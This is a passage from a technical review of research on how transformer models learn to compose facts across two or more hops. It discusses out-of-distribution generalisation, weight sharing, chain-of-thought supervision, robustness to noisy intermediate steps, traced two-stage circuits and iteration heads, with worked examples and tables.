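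Putting OOD facts in the right position was not enough without ID facts in the same form. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ID facts link the new form to the two-hop questions, because the network trains on the same facts in both. The network may then process the placeholder strings with its existing second-hop lookup, which would give the upper layers the OOD facts they lacked. This would fit the findings of Zhang and colleagues, but Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy and did no causal tracing, so the network may have produced the answers another way.

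Other changes to the data have had no such effect. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 networks on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One group also appeared in text that combined facts, such as a friend's date of birth, and the researchers tried nine ways of writing this text. With the best, accuracy on two-hop questions was 76% for people in this group who had been left out of the final round of training. For people who had appeared only in ordinary biographies, accuracy was 1% to 2% with all nine.

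This is consistent with Venuto and Venuto's result, because none of the nine methods changed how training presented the facts about the second group. It suggests that practice in combining facts about some people will not by itself carry over to others. Changes to the data apparently have to apply to the facts the network will later need to combine.

### Architecture and data together

Changes to the architecture can also enable a network trained on the usual data to answer OOD questions. Kohli and colleagues trained a four-layer block on a full-size dataset. When the input went through the block once, the network never learned to answer OOD–OOD questions. It learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the data when the input went through the block twice, and after about 2,000 when it went through four times.

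Zhang and colleagues used the same weight sharing as Wang and colleagues and got a similar result. They report 97% accuracy on both mixed types of question and 84% on OOD–OOD questions, although elsewhere in the paper they give the OOD–OOD figure as 60%. On facts from Wikidata, OOD–OOD accuracy was 66%. The weight-sharing network needed about 1.2 million training steps, roughly a third as many as the ordinary network.

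Sharing weights is not always enough, however. The network in *DiscoLoop* also ran one block twice, but it correctly answered only 71.1% of ID questions and 8.3% of OOD questions. Its test was harder, because the OOD facts concerned 500 entities that did not appear in any two-hop training question. Its ratio was also only 2.0, so some of the gap may come from having fewer two-hop examples.

*DiscoLoop* reports that the first run identified the bridge entity with a probability of almost 1, even on OOD questions, and that the second run had access to every fact. But the state that the first run passed on was not very similar to the bridge entity's token embedding. Their cosine similarity was 0.27 on OOD questions, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.68 for a similar comparison in their more successful network.

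To test whether this mismatch caused the errors, the researchers blended the state with the embedding of its top-ranked entity, without further training. When the embedding made up 10% of the blend, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about half, accuracy on both ID and OOD questions approached 100%.

Out-of-distribution failure in ordinary networks therefore comes from the combination of architecture and data. Changing either can greatly reduce it, but repeating the layers helps only to the extent that the second pass can use the state the first pass produces. Chain-of-thought supervision avoids this problem because the second hop starts from a written token.

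## Writing out the intermediate answer: accuracy, speed and noise

With chain-of-thought (CoT) supervision, a model no longer has to do both lookups in one forward pass, so it should avoid the out-of-distribution (OOD) failure of answer-only training. Yao and colleagues tested this by training models both ways on the same facts. They then put wrong entities into some of the written steps to see how much harm the errors would do. They first posted the study in February 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. An earlier version was titled *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training*.

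### The setup and the two losses

The data follow the recipe of Wang and colleagues, with 2,000 entities, 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. Yao and colleagues tried six composed-to-atomic ratios, from 0.001 to 12.6, and GPT-2-style models with two, four and eight layers. For a two-hop question, the two kinds of training minimise these losses:

answer-only loss = −log p(e₃ | e₁, r₁, r₂)

CoT loss = −log p(e₂ | e₁, r₁, r₂) − log p(e₃ | e₁, r₁, r₂, e₂)

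Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so each term is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

Suppose that on the Paris question a CoT model gives *France* a probability of 0.9 and then, with *France* in the text, gives *Europe* a probability of 0.5. The two loss terms, in natural logarithms, are 0.11 and 0.69, so most of the correction goes to the second lookup. An answer-only model that gives *Europe* a probability of 0.45 has the same total loss of 0.80, but that total doesn't show which lookup went wrong.

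Each term of the CoT loss is also close to an atomic fact that the model already trains on. For the first term, the model predicts *France* after *Paris, capital-of, located-in*, which is the fact about Paris with an extra token to ignore. For the second, it predicts *Europe* after *Paris, capital-of, located-in, France*, which is the fact about France with the relation before the entity and two irrelevant tokens in front. Besides the facts, the model has to learn to look them up in these two new formats. OOD questions test whether it can do this for facts it has seen only in the plain format.

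### How fast accuracy rises

At a ratio of 7.2, the eight-layer CoT model answers nearly all ID test questions within about 4,000 steps, or between six and seven passes through the data. The learning rate is still warming up for the first 2,000 of those steps. The answer-only model needed about 14,000 steps just to fit its training questions and roughly 700,000 to do well on the ID test. The CoT model's OOD accuracy also rises, whereas Yao and colleagues saw no OOD generalisation from answer-only training after millions of steps.

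Depth makes little difference to the outcome. The researchers trained models of all three depths at ratios of 3.6, 7.2 and 12.6, and the larger ones needed fewer steps but behaved the same way. After 20,000 steps, the two-layer model averaged 100.0% on ID questions and 99.4% on OOD questions over three runs. The split leaves each entity with one OOD fact on average, giving about 2,000 OOD questions, so 99.4% accuracy means about a dozen mistakes.

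The networks with repeated layers needed far more training to answer OOD questions without written steps. Zhang and colleagues' version took about 1.2 million training steps and still got a sizeable share of the questions wrong. The comparison with CoT models is loose because they get more information from each example (the bridge entity as well as the answer) and run one more forward pass per question. Still, it shows that a shallow network has enough capacity for the task when each pass requires only one lookup.

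### Two training phases

In the four-layer model at a ratio of 7.2, OOD accuracy starts to rise at about 4,000 steps. Yao and colleagues therefore divide training into an ID generalisation phase, up to step 4,000, and an OOD generalisation phase, from step 5,000 to 8,000. These phases do not correspond to the two stages of the finished circuit, because ID questions already require both lookups.

The order may be due to how often the model sees each fact. With CoT supervision, every two-hop example trains the model on both of its facts. At this ratio, an ID fact appears in the training data once by itself, about seven times as a first hop and about seven times as a second hop, while an OOD fact appears only once, by itself. In 4,000 steps, the model sees each ID fact about 100 times and each OOD fact six or seven times. Some of the delay could come from learning the OOD facts at all, and some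 from learning to look them up in the two-hop format. Plotting accuracy on single OOD facts over the same steps would separate the two.

In answer-only training, a higher ratio of two-hop examples to facts brought generalisation forward. With CoT supervision, however, Yao and colleagues found that a lower ratio can speed up OOD generalisation, although a very low one may leave the model with too few examples to learn from (a ratio of 0.001 gives only 38 two-hop examples). They call the result counter-intuitive and suggest that a higher ratio makes the training set more complex, so the model spends longer memorising it.

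The effect could also follow from how they measured speed. They counted training steps, and each step covers 512 examples whatever the ratio. If batches draw evenly from the whole training set, adding two-hop examples reduces the share of each batch left for single facts:

| Composed-to-atomic ratio | Two-hop training examples | Average appearances of each OOD fact in 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34,200 | 27.6 |
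| 1.8 | 68,400 | 18.9 |
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 11.6 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 6.5 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 3.9 |

At the lowest ratio in the table, the model trains on each OOD fact seven times as often per step as at the highest. This might explain much of the difference in speed, even if memorisation takes no longer. Measuring speed in passes through the data instead of steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

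Yao and colleagues also measured gradients in the four-layer model. A gradient gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would lower the loss. The gradient for a weight matrix is also a matrix, and the researchers summarised it by its *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts along one of its independent directions. For example, a gradient with singular values 5 and 0 has the same overall size by the usual measure (the square root of the sum of squares) as one with singular values 3 and 4, but the second has a nuclear norm of 7 rather than 5 because it spreads its effect over two directions.

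The gradients in every layer were larger in the ID phase than in the OOD phase. The researchers link this to earlier work in which training on detailed reasoning steps produced smaller gradients, which better distinguished correct from irrelevant reasoning.

This measurement is weak evidence about what changes between the phases. Only training examples produce gradients, and the model has presumably fitted most of them by step 4,000, so the gradients would probably shrink whatever the network was learning. The measurement is equally compatible with a new mechanism forming in the second phase and with an existing mechanism extending to more facts, which Zhang and colleagues found for OOD first hops in answer-only training.

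### What the OOD test covers

Yao and colleagues write that their OOD questions involve "entirely novel relation composition patterns", but the split of facts in their appendix would not guarantee this. They reason that because the ID and OOD groups share no facts, the questions built from them can't share a relation pair. But questions with no facts in common can still use the same pair. In the toy dataset, the Paris and Lima questions share no facts, yet both combine *capital-of* with *located-in*.

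He and colleagues also split "the set of all atomic facts", and *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning*, The Decoder's news report on the study by Wang and colleagues, describes the same procedure.

At a ratio of 7.2, each relation pair has 6.84 training examples on average. If the split is random, the share of pairs with no example is about e^(−6.84), or 0.1%. Only about two of the roughly 2,000 OOD questions would then use an unseen pair, so a model could get both wrong and still score 99.9%. OOD accuracy at this ratio therefore barely measures performance on unseen pairs.

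At lower ratios the same calculation gives a very different result:

| Composed-to-atomic ratio | Average training examples per relation pair | Estimated share of pairs never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 43% |
| 1.8 | 1.71 | 18% |
| 3.6 | 3.42 | 3% |
| 7.2 | 6.84 | 0.1% |
| 12.6 | 11.97 | less than 0.001% |

At a ratio of 0.9, any OOD accuracy above about 57% would require correct answers to some questions with unseen pairs. Low-ratio runs could therefore test the claim directly if the researchers scored seen and unseen pairs separately. But the same share of ID and OOD test questions would use unseen pairs, so the ID/OOD split would still not separate seen pairs from unseen ones.

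The data-generation script in the paper's public code should show which split the experiment used. If it held out relation pairs, the result is stronger than it appears from the appendix, because the model had to handle new pairs as well as unchained facts. If it split facts at random, it shows that a model can learn the two-step format from some facts and apply it to others. The comparison with answer-only training holds either way, since both models were given the same test.

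The split matters more for explaining why the answer-only model fails. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to "unseen compositional patterns". Under a random split of facts, the answer-only model had seen almost every relation pair in training and still answered no OOD questions correctly, so unfamiliar pairs cannot be the reason. The better explanation, which Zhang and colleagues tested, is that the upper layers cannot look up a fact that has never served as a second hop.

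### Training on wrong steps

To see how much the result depends on correct steps, Yao and colleagues replaced entities in a share of the two-hop training targets with randomly chosen ones. They used the two-layer model and left the single facts correct. The target for the Munich question, *Germany, Europe*, might become:

- *Germany, Lima*, with only the second step wrong
- *Peru, Europe*, with only the first step wrong
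- *Peru, Lima*, with both steps wrong

The table gives accuracy on ID and OOD test questions after 20,000 steps. A dash marks a noise level with no reported accuracy for that condition.

| Share of two-hop examples with noise | Second step wrong (ID / OOD) | First step wrong (ID / OOD) | Both steps wrong (ID / OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 / 99.4 | 100.0 / 99.4 | 100.0 / 99.4 |
| 5% | 99.0 / 97.8 | 53.3 / 51.3 | 55.4 / 53.7 |
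| 10% | – | 29.7 / 29.5 | 29.8 / 27.1 |
| 20% | 95.1 / 77.6 | 10.6 / 7.5 | 11.5 / 8.4 |
| 40% | 86.6 / 49.1 | 1.8 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.3 |
| 60% | 70.4 / 30.9 | – | – |
| 80% | 42.6 / 14.8 | – | – |

Errors in the first step reduce accuracy far more than errors in the second. The model still answers 77.6% of OOD questions correctly when 20% of examples have a wrong second step, but only 7.5% when the same share have a wrong first step. Having a wrong bridge entity in just 5% of examples roughly halves accuracy.

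The first step must itself be easier for noise to damage, since the way an early mistake carries forward can't explain this difference. A model that writes *Peru* for Munich will probably go on to *South America*, but a mistake in the second step spoils the final answer just as surely. If noise made the two steps equally unreliable, accuracy would therefore be about the same in both conditions. Each ID fact also appears about as often in one position as in the other, so the noise reaches both steps at the same rate.

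Part of the reason may be that the first step shares computation with the single facts. In a decoder-only model, the hidden states at *Munich, city-in* are the same whether or not another relation follows. Training the model to write the wrong bridge, *Peru*, therefore changes some of the computation it uses for the single fact (Munich, city-in, Germany). A wrong final answer affects a later step, where the model reads the bridge entity it has written.

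Accuracy on single facts fits this explanation. It fell to 89.6% for ID facts and 77.0% for OOD facts when 40% of first steps were wrong, but never fell below 99.2% when second steps were wrong, even at 80% noise.

A wrong bridge also stays in the training text. In the second example above, the model has to predict *Europe* after reading *Peru*, so it is trained on a wrong second step too. This may be why also corrupting the final answer makes hardly any difference. But it cannot explain most of the loss, because the model still performs well when only the second step is wrong.

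Yao and colleagues traced one error to a particular training example. After training with 5% noise, the model received a question that began with entity 1567 and relation 32. The correct bridge was entity 1002, but the model wrote 1640. A noisy training example had the same entity and first relation, a different second relation, and 1640 as the bridge.

Given only the single fact, the model still ranked entity 1002 first and entity 1640 second. On two-hop questions with the same first hop, it reversed the order. The error had spread to these questions from one noisy example.

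Errors that spread in this way cannot explain the OOD results, though. OOD facts never appear in two-hop training examples, so no noisy example contained them. Yet OOD accuracy fell as far as ID accuracy when the first step was wrong. The noise must have damaged something the model uses for all two-hop questions.

One possibility is that the model began using the second relation to predict the bridge. The correct bridge depends only on the first two tokens, but to reproduce a wrong bridge for one question and the right one for its neighbours, the model has to use the second relation too. This could interfere with questions about any fact. However, a similar argument applies to the second step, where fitting a wrong answer means using tokens that should not affect it. It is still unclear why the second step is so much less affected.

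Part of the answer may be that the model can keep wrong second steps separate from its general procedure. With 80% noise in the second step, it scored 97.3% on its training questions and 42.6% on the ID test, so it must have memorised many wrong targets. With 20% noise in the first step, it scored only 74.9% on its training questions, although 80% of them had correct targets, so it also failed on some questions whose targets were correct.

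OOD accuracy falls more than ID accuracy when only the second step is wrong, even though the noise affects no OOD fact. A likely reason is that ID facts still appear in many correct two-hop examples, while the model can answer an OOD question only if the general procedure carries over.

During training, ID accuracy rises and then falls, and OOD accuracy starts to rise as ID accuracy falls. ID accuracy may begin to fall when the model starts to memorise the wrong answers. If so, the figures at 20,000 steps would depend partly on when the researchers stopped training.

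Yao and colleagues conclude from these results that CoT training tolerates some noise, and that a model is almost unaffected below 20%. This conclusion is too broad, because it describes only wrong final answers, not wrong bridges. Even for wrong final answers, they report only one noise level below 20%. For anyone preparing such training data, checking the intermediate answers would matter more than checking the final ones.

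False training data is not always harmful. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) added synthetic data to real-world facts to raise the ratio of composed to atomic facts, and found that even factually incorrect additions can strengthen the circuits that models use for reasoning. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' result on noise, because a false fact can still combine with other facts in a regular way. Every fact in their synthetic dataset is invented, and the model still learns well from them, but the noise breaks the rule that connects a question to its steps.

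### Fine-tuning on school mathematics

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, on 100,000 mathematics questions from the MetaMathQA dataset. They trained one version of each model on the final answers alone and another on worked solutions, then tested all four versions on the 1,319 school-level word problems in the GSM8K test set.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on answers alone | Trained on worked solutions |
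|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.13% | 22.79% | 74.01% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.56% | 19.21% | 78.81% |

The gains from worked solutions are large, but they may not reflect a new ability. Both models had already been pretrained extensively, and a low score before fine-tuning could mean that a model was answering too soon or in the wrong format. Training on answers alone encourages a model to skip its working, which would explain why Llama got worse. Distinguishing a new skill from a recovered one would require testing the original models on prompts that include a few worked solutions in the right format.

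An experiment on Qwen suggests that the model can recover from noise in the worked solutions used for fine-tuning. The researchers corrupted the mathematical expressions by leaving out steps or changing results, but kept the surrounding words and the final answer. Their example contains several false equations and still ends with the correct value. They fine-tuned the model for only 1,000 training steps at each noise level. It scored 69.37% with clean solutions and 68.83% at the highest noise level.

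In the two-layer model, making 5% of the intermediate answers wrong was enough to halve accuracy. If Qwen had been learning arithmetic from the worked solutions, false equations should have hurt it badly too. It more likely knew the arithmetic already and learned from the examples to write out its reasoning before answering. Yao and colleagues argue that the result supports their findings on noise because the corrupted solutions preserve the pattern of reasoning. But the two-layer model had to learn both facts and procedure from the same data, so the two experiments test different things.

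Another test used Llama 2 7B, an older model, and two-hop questions drawn from Wikidata. The model was trained on 6,442 questions that it could already answer and tested on 2,320 for which it had learned both facts but failed to combine them. Because only the combination was missing, this test is a better match for the synthetic task.

Their evidence is thin, however. The test loss fell along with the training loss, and they describe only one successful output, for a question about the capital of a person's country of citizenship. The model began its answer with *Washington*, although its training targets named the country first. If the model generalised here, it did so without writing the bridge entity.

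## The two-stage circuit in eight-layer and two-layer models

The circuit that Yao and colleagues traced in their eight-layer CoT model has two stages, one for each token the model writes.

For the Paris question, stage one is the forward pass over *Paris, capital-of, located-in*. The model combines information from *Paris* and *capital-of* in the hidden state at *located-in*, the last token. By a middle layer, this state holds *France*. Residual connections, the additions that let a hidden state keep information from earlier layers, carry *France* through the remaining layers. The model then writes *France*.

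Stage two is the forward pass over *Paris, capital-of, located-in, France*. The last token is now *France*, and its hidden state takes in *located-in* from the previous position. By the final layer, this state encodes *Europe*. *Paris* and *capital-of* are still in the text, but the circuit doesn't use them.

| | Answer-only model | CoT model, stage one | CoT model, stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last input token | located-in | located-in | France |
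| Tokens that determine the output | Paris, capital-of, located-in | Paris, capital-of | located-in, France |
| Where the model holds *France* | Hidden state above *capital-of* | Hidden state above *located-in* | Input token |
| Output | Europe | France | Europe |

The two stages match the two terms of the CoT loss. Each pass does one lookup, which can start from tokens. In the answer-only model, the upper layers instead have to look up a fact about France from a hidden state, and Zhang and colleagues traced the OOD failure to that step.

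*Feature Resemblance* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a written token might help. It proves, for a simplified model, that training on A → B and B → C does not lead to A → C unless the training data also contains B → B, which it calls an identity bridge. In the toy dataset, that would be an example with *France* as both input and target. It would connect France as the answer to one fact with France as the start of another, which a model could otherwise learn as unrelated. Writing the bridge entity makes this connection without any training, because the output token *France* becomes the next input token. The proof covers only the simplified model. Wang and colleagues' answer-only model learned ID questions without identity examples, but it was trained on two-hop questions.

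The circuit diagram for the eight-layer model includes states from only the input, one middle layer and the output, so it doesn't show how *France* reaches the position above *located-in*. The model could look up *France* above *capital-of*, as it does for the single fact, and then copy the result across. It could also copy *Paris* and *capital-of* across and do the lookup above *located-in*. Wrong first steps damaged single facts, which suggests that the two share some computation, but they could share it on either route.

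### How the researchers traced the circuit

Yao and colleagues applied causal tracing to each pass separately. As in the answer-only experiment, the altered run changed only the token directly below the state being tested. If swapping in the altered state did not change the model's top-ranked output, they pruned the state from the circuit. They do not give a number of examples or a cut-off for this rule, so it is unclear how weak a state's influence had to be for them to remove it.

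Taken literally, the rule would also remove the most important state in stage one. The state above *located-in* holds the bridge entity, *France*, which depends only on *Paris* and *capital-of*. Replacing *located-in* with *official-language* should therefore leave *France* in place, and swapping in the altered state would have no effect. A proper test of this state has to change an earlier token. One could run *Lima, capital-of, located-in* and put the state above *located-in* into the Paris question. If the model then wrote *Peru*, it would be using the bridge entity in that state.

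The finding for stage two is that *Paris* and *capital-of* have no effect. In the input *Lima, capital-of, located-in, France*, the written bridge entity, *France*, contradicts the start of the question. A model should output *Europe* if it uses the written bridge entity and *South America* if it goes back to the start. The circuit of Yao and colleagues predicts *Europe*.

### Whether finding the bridge entity early helps

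For ID questions, the bridge entity becomes readable at layer 3 in the CoT model and at layer 5 in the answer-only model. For OOD questions, it becomes readable at layer 5 in the CoT model. Yao and colleagues suggest that resolving the bridge entity at a lower layer could improve performance because "more layers remain available for processing the second hop". They present this as an intuition, and their circuit gives reasons to doubt it.

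The second hop happens in the next forward pass, which starts again at layer 1, so it can use all eight layers whether *France* appeared at layer 3 or layer 5 of the previous pass. In stage one, the layers after the one where *France* appears only carry it to the output.

The traced circuit contains no step in which those spare layers also begin to look up *Europe* and leave the result for stage two to retrieve. Such a step could make the spare layers matter, and it is possible in principle in a decoder-only model because the state above *France* can attend to the states above earlier tokens. The tracing procedure also relies on the answer changing when a different bridge entity replaces the written one, so the written token strongly influences the second hop.

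The layer at which a model resolves the bridge entity also does not predict which questions it can answer. The CoT model resolves the bridge entity at layer 5 on OOD questions and answers them. The answer-only model resolves it at layer 5 on ID questions but answers them only after very long training. Wang and colleagues also found the bridge entity at layer 5 on OOD questions, but their model never learned to answer them. A two-layer CoT model has at most one layer left after finding the bridge entity, yet it answers nearly every OOD question.

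The comparison between models also mixes two positions, since the answer-only figure is for the hidden state at *capital-of* and the CoT figures are for the hidden state at *located-in*. If the number of layers left were the main factor, the answer-only model would benefit more from finding *France* early, because it must also complete the second hop in the same forward pass.

Comparing layers 3 and 5 within the CoT model is fairer because both figures refer to the same position. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to OOD questions being harder. It could also arise because the model trains on each ID fact far more often than on each OOD fact, in which case more training might close it. In answer-only training, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the layer at which the bridge entity becomes readable changed only during early memorisation.

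### A two-layer circuit built by hand

Yao and colleagues found the same two stages in a two-layer model. The token the model writes is fed back in at the first layer, so two passes through the two layers give four sequential layers of computation, with the same weights used twice. The researchers suggest this may help explain what CoT adds to a transformer's abilities. They also relate their circuit to iteration heads, an attention pattern other researchers had described in two-layer models.

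A small version of such a network, for the toy dataset, shows what each part has to do, though a trained model may divide the work differently. Suppose each hidden state has three slots, for an entity, a relation and an answer. Each token starts with its own name in the entity or relation slot, and the weights do the following.

1. **Layer 1 attention.** Each position copies the entity or relation from the position before it, into the same slots that its own token uses.
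2. **Layer 1 feedforward.** There is one neuron for each atomic fact. The neuron for (France, located-in, Europe) computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x is the amount of *France* in the entity slot and y is the amount of *located-in* in the relation slot. The result is 1 if both are present once and 0 if only one of them is. When the neuron is active, it puts *Europe* in the answer slot.
3. **Layer 2 attention.** Each position copies the answer from the latest position that has one, which may be its own.
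4. **Output.** The model writes the token in the answer slot. The layer 2 feedforward block has nothing to do.

The table follows the Paris question through these steps, with the written bridge entity included.

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before | Answer after layer 1 | Answer after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | capital-of | Paris | France | France |
| 3 | located-in | capital-of | None | France |
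| 4 | France | located-in | Europe | Europe |

No later step uses the state at position 1 (*Paris*). In stage one, the input ends at position 3. Layer 1 retrieves no fact there because *capital-of* and *located-in* are both relations, so layer 2 fetches *France* from position 2 and the model outputs it. In stage two, the input ends at position 4, where layer 1 has combined *France* and *located-in*, and the model outputs *Europe*. For the single fact *Paris, capital-of*, the input ends at position 2, and the model outputs *France* using the same weights.

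The circuit needs no extra parts to answer the Lima question, because training on single facts supplies the neurons for (Lima, capital-of, Peru) and (Peru, located-in, South America), and the attention patterns work for any entity. Unlike the answer-only circuit, it needs only one copy of each fact. But two copies of the same relation would also push x + y − 1 above zero, so the circuit would need an extra check for questions that use a relation twice in a row.

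A trained model cannot give each fact its own neuron. A GPT-2 feedforward block with hidden states of 768 numbers has 3,072 neurons, so two layers have 6,144, but the main dataset has 40,000 atomic facts.

For these short questions, one layer would be enough if its attention heads chose tokens by position. At positions 2 and 3, one head could fetch the token at position 1 and another the token at position 2. At position 4, the heads could fetch *France* and *located-in*. The feedforward block would then look up the pair they fetched. The smallest model that Yao and colleagues trained had two layers, so their result shows that two layers are enough but doesn't show that two are necessary.

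### What the two-hop examples have to teach

In stage two, the model looks up a fact with the entity and relation in reverse order. It receives *located-in, France*, whereas the single fact is written *France, located-in*, and it has to produce the answer at the entity's position instead of the relation's.

The hand-built circuit works with the entity and relation in either order because it adds the two tokens in shared slots, and a sum does not depend on order. Training on single facts does not require this, because attention always copies in the entity and the relation is always the position's own token. A trained model could instead keep the copied token and the position's own token in separate parts of the hidden state, and its lookup would then fail if the entity and relation swapped places.

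The two-hop examples with CoT supervision therefore have to teach the model to predict an answer at the position of an entity token, which single facts never require. The model also has to learn to use the relation just before the bridge entity, ignore the earlier one, and combine the entity and relation in a form that lets it retrieve facts it learned with the two in the opposite order.

For ID facts, the model could avoid this last requirement by storing each fact a second time, with the relation first. But the training data never presents an OOD fact in that order, so the two-layer model's high OOD accuracy is good evidence that it learned a general way to convert one order into the other. He and colleagues got fast results from answer-only training by adding two-hop questions about every OOD fact in their test, whereas with CoT supervision, two-hop examples about other facts are enough.

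The trained model probably does not share facts between the two orders as completely as the hand-built one. In the hand-built circuit, a false second step such as *Germany, Lima* would interfere with the neuron that stores (Germany, located-in, Europe). Yet when Yao and colleagues trained models on many false second steps, accuracy on single facts barely fell. When they traced the circuits in these models, they found that stage one had formed relatively well and that most of the damage was in stage two, even though both stages use the same layers.

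These results don't show which stage forms first, because the researchers mapped the circuit only in trained models. Stage one might come first, since it can use the entity and relation in the same order as in single facts. A simple test would be to score the two written tokens separately throughout training, giving the model the correct bridge entity before it writes the final answer.

### Questions with three hops

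Suppose the toy dataset also contains the fact (BMW, based-in, Munich). The three-hop question *BMW, based-in, city-in, located-in* then has the target *Munich, Germany, Europe*. Yao and colleagues trained a model with CoT supervision on single facts and two-hop questions only, and it failed to generalise to three-hop questions of this form.

The same model did well when they split each question into two:

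- *BMW, based-in, city-in*, with the target *Munich, Germany*
- *Munich, city-in, located-in*, with the target *Germany, Europe*

They counted a three-hop question as correct if the model got both halves right. This success is little evidence of three-hop reasoning, because each half is an ordinary two-hop question and the researchers did the splitting. But it does show that the model's failure on unsplit questions was not due to missing facts. Yao and colleagues see that failure as another failure of composition, in which two-hop questions take the place of atomic facts and no training example combines them.

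The hand-built circuit fails on the same question. At the last relation, *located-in*, layer 2 fetches the latest answer, *Munich*, so the circuit gets the first written step right. In the next pass, the last token is *Munich*, and layer 1 copies the token before it, *located-in*, instead of the relation it needs, *city-in*, which is one position further back. The circuit has no neuron for *Munich* and *located-in*, so it doesn't find *Germany*.

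In a question with n hops, the relation needed for the next step is always n − 1 positions before the latest written entity, which is one position for two-hop questions and two for three-hop questions. Training only on two-hop questions does not require a model to look two positions back. GPT-2 also learns a separate embedding for each position, and the embeddings for the later positions in a longer question may have had little or no training. Scoring each written token separately would show whether the trained model goes wrong at the same point as the hand-built one.

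Yao and colleagues then added three-hop examples to the training data, 3.6 for each individual fact. Accuracy on three-hop questions rose above 90% on both the ID and OOD tests. They traced the new model and found a three-stage circuit. On the BMW question, stage one would use *BMW* and *based-in*, stage two *Munich* and *city-in*, and stage three *Germany* and *located-in*.

The researchers conclude that the number of stages matches the number of steps in the training text. This partly follows from their method, because they trace one forward pass for each written token, and a three-hop question has three such tokens. The tokens that each pass depends on are more informative, because they show that every stage after the first combines the latest entity with the next relation.

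### Whether the model has internalised the steps

Yao and colleagues say that CoT training "internalizes" reasoning steps into the model. If this means that the model learns to produce the steps itself, the evidence supports the claim. The model doesn't need to be given *France* at test time, and its weights contain a procedure that finds bridge entities even for OOD questions.

The word can also mean, more strongly, that a model can do without the steps it first learned to write. The two-stage circuit does not show that CoT supervision achieves this. The two stages connect through the output, where the model reduces the 768 numbers in the final hidden state to a single token. In the stage-one circuit, the upper layers carry *France* to the output and do not go on to look up *Europe*.

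Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they would like to see multi-step reasoning "within a single computational process", and they tested this in CoT-trained models. They gave the models the start entity and both relations, followed by a mask token in place of the bridge entity, and doubled the number of layers by reusing the existing weights. The model could still predict the final answer from the last layer's hidden state at the mask token.

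On the Paris question, the first run through the layers would produce *France* above *located-in*, as in stage one. In the second run, the state above the mask would have to get both *France* and *located-in*, most likely from that same position, and look up *Europe*. This requires that the final state of one run work as the starting state of the next, and that *located-in* remain in a state that now mainly represents *France*.

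*DiscoLoop* reported that this can go wrong even when a network trains with repeated layers. The description of the masked-token test does not make clear whether the network had repeated layers during training or only in the test. If they were repeated only in the test, the result would be much more surprising, because it would mean that CoT supervision had taught the model to produce states that its first layer can use, although nothing in training required this.

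The evidence is too limited to establish that. Yao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the test and do not separate ID from OOD questions. Two controls would help. The first is to run the same masked input through the normal number of layers. If the model still predicts *Europe*, repeating the layers cannot be the explanation. The second is to replace the state for *France* with one for *Peru* between the two runs. If the model uses the bridge entity, its answer should change to *South America*.

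If both controls gave the expected results, the test would show that a hidden state, and not only a written token, can connect the two lookups when the model gets a second run through its layers. It would not show that the model can do two hops in one ordinary forward pass, because two passes do as much sequential computation as one pass through a network with twice as many layers.

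## Iteration heads: a two-layer circuit for longer chains

The hand-built two-hop circuit fails on three-hop questions because the relation it needs is no longer just before the latest entity. A circuit that works for chains of different lengths has to calculate where the next input is. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) found such a circuit in two-layer transformers trained with CoT supervision. They called its attention pattern, which fetches the current state and the next input at every written step, an *iteration head*.

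### Iterative tasks

An *iterative task* has a sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_L and a state that starts at s₀ = 0. Each new state is a function of the previous state and the next input:

s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t)

With CoT supervision, the training target is the full list of states, and the last state is the answer. Cabannes and colleagues used three tasks with this structure.

| Task | Inputs | Update F(s, x) | Example inputs | Written states |
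|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0 or 1 | x | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Parity | 0 or 1 | s + x, modulo 2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Polynomial | 0 to 10 | sx + 1, modulo 11 | 3, 5, 2 | 1, 6, 2 |

Parity indicates whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the polynomial task, the order of the inputs matters. For example, 3, 2, 5 leads to 5 instead of 2.

Two-hop questions have the same form, with entities as states, relations as inputs and fact lookup as the update. But their update is a table of 40,000 facts, whereas parity has four combinations of state and input and the polynomial task has 121. Most of the difficulty in parity and the polynomial task is therefore finding the right input at each step.

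A transformer that did one update per layer without writing down its states would run out of layers on long sequences. Writing down each state lets the same two layers do every update.

### The circuit, layer by layer

Each training string starts with a token naming the task, followed by the inputs, an end-of-input marker, the states and an end marker. Counting from 0, the inputs are at positions 1 to L and the end-of-input marker is at L + 1. To write state s_t, the model starts from the token at position L + t, which is the previous state. For the first step, the end-of-input marker stands in for s₀. The circuit then works as follows.

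1. **Layer 1 attention** finds the end-of-input marker and copies its position, L + 1.
2. **Layer 1 feedforward** subtracts that from the current position to get the number of the next input: (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1 = t.
3. **Layer 2 attention** fetches the token at position t, which is x_t.
4. **Layer 2 feedforward** combines x_t with the previous state, which residual connections have preserved, and computes F.

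Only the last step depends on the task. On the parity input 1, 0, 1, 1, the end-of-input marker is at position 5, and the model writes the four states like this:

| Last token | Its position | Subtraction | Input fetched | Update | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-input marker | 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
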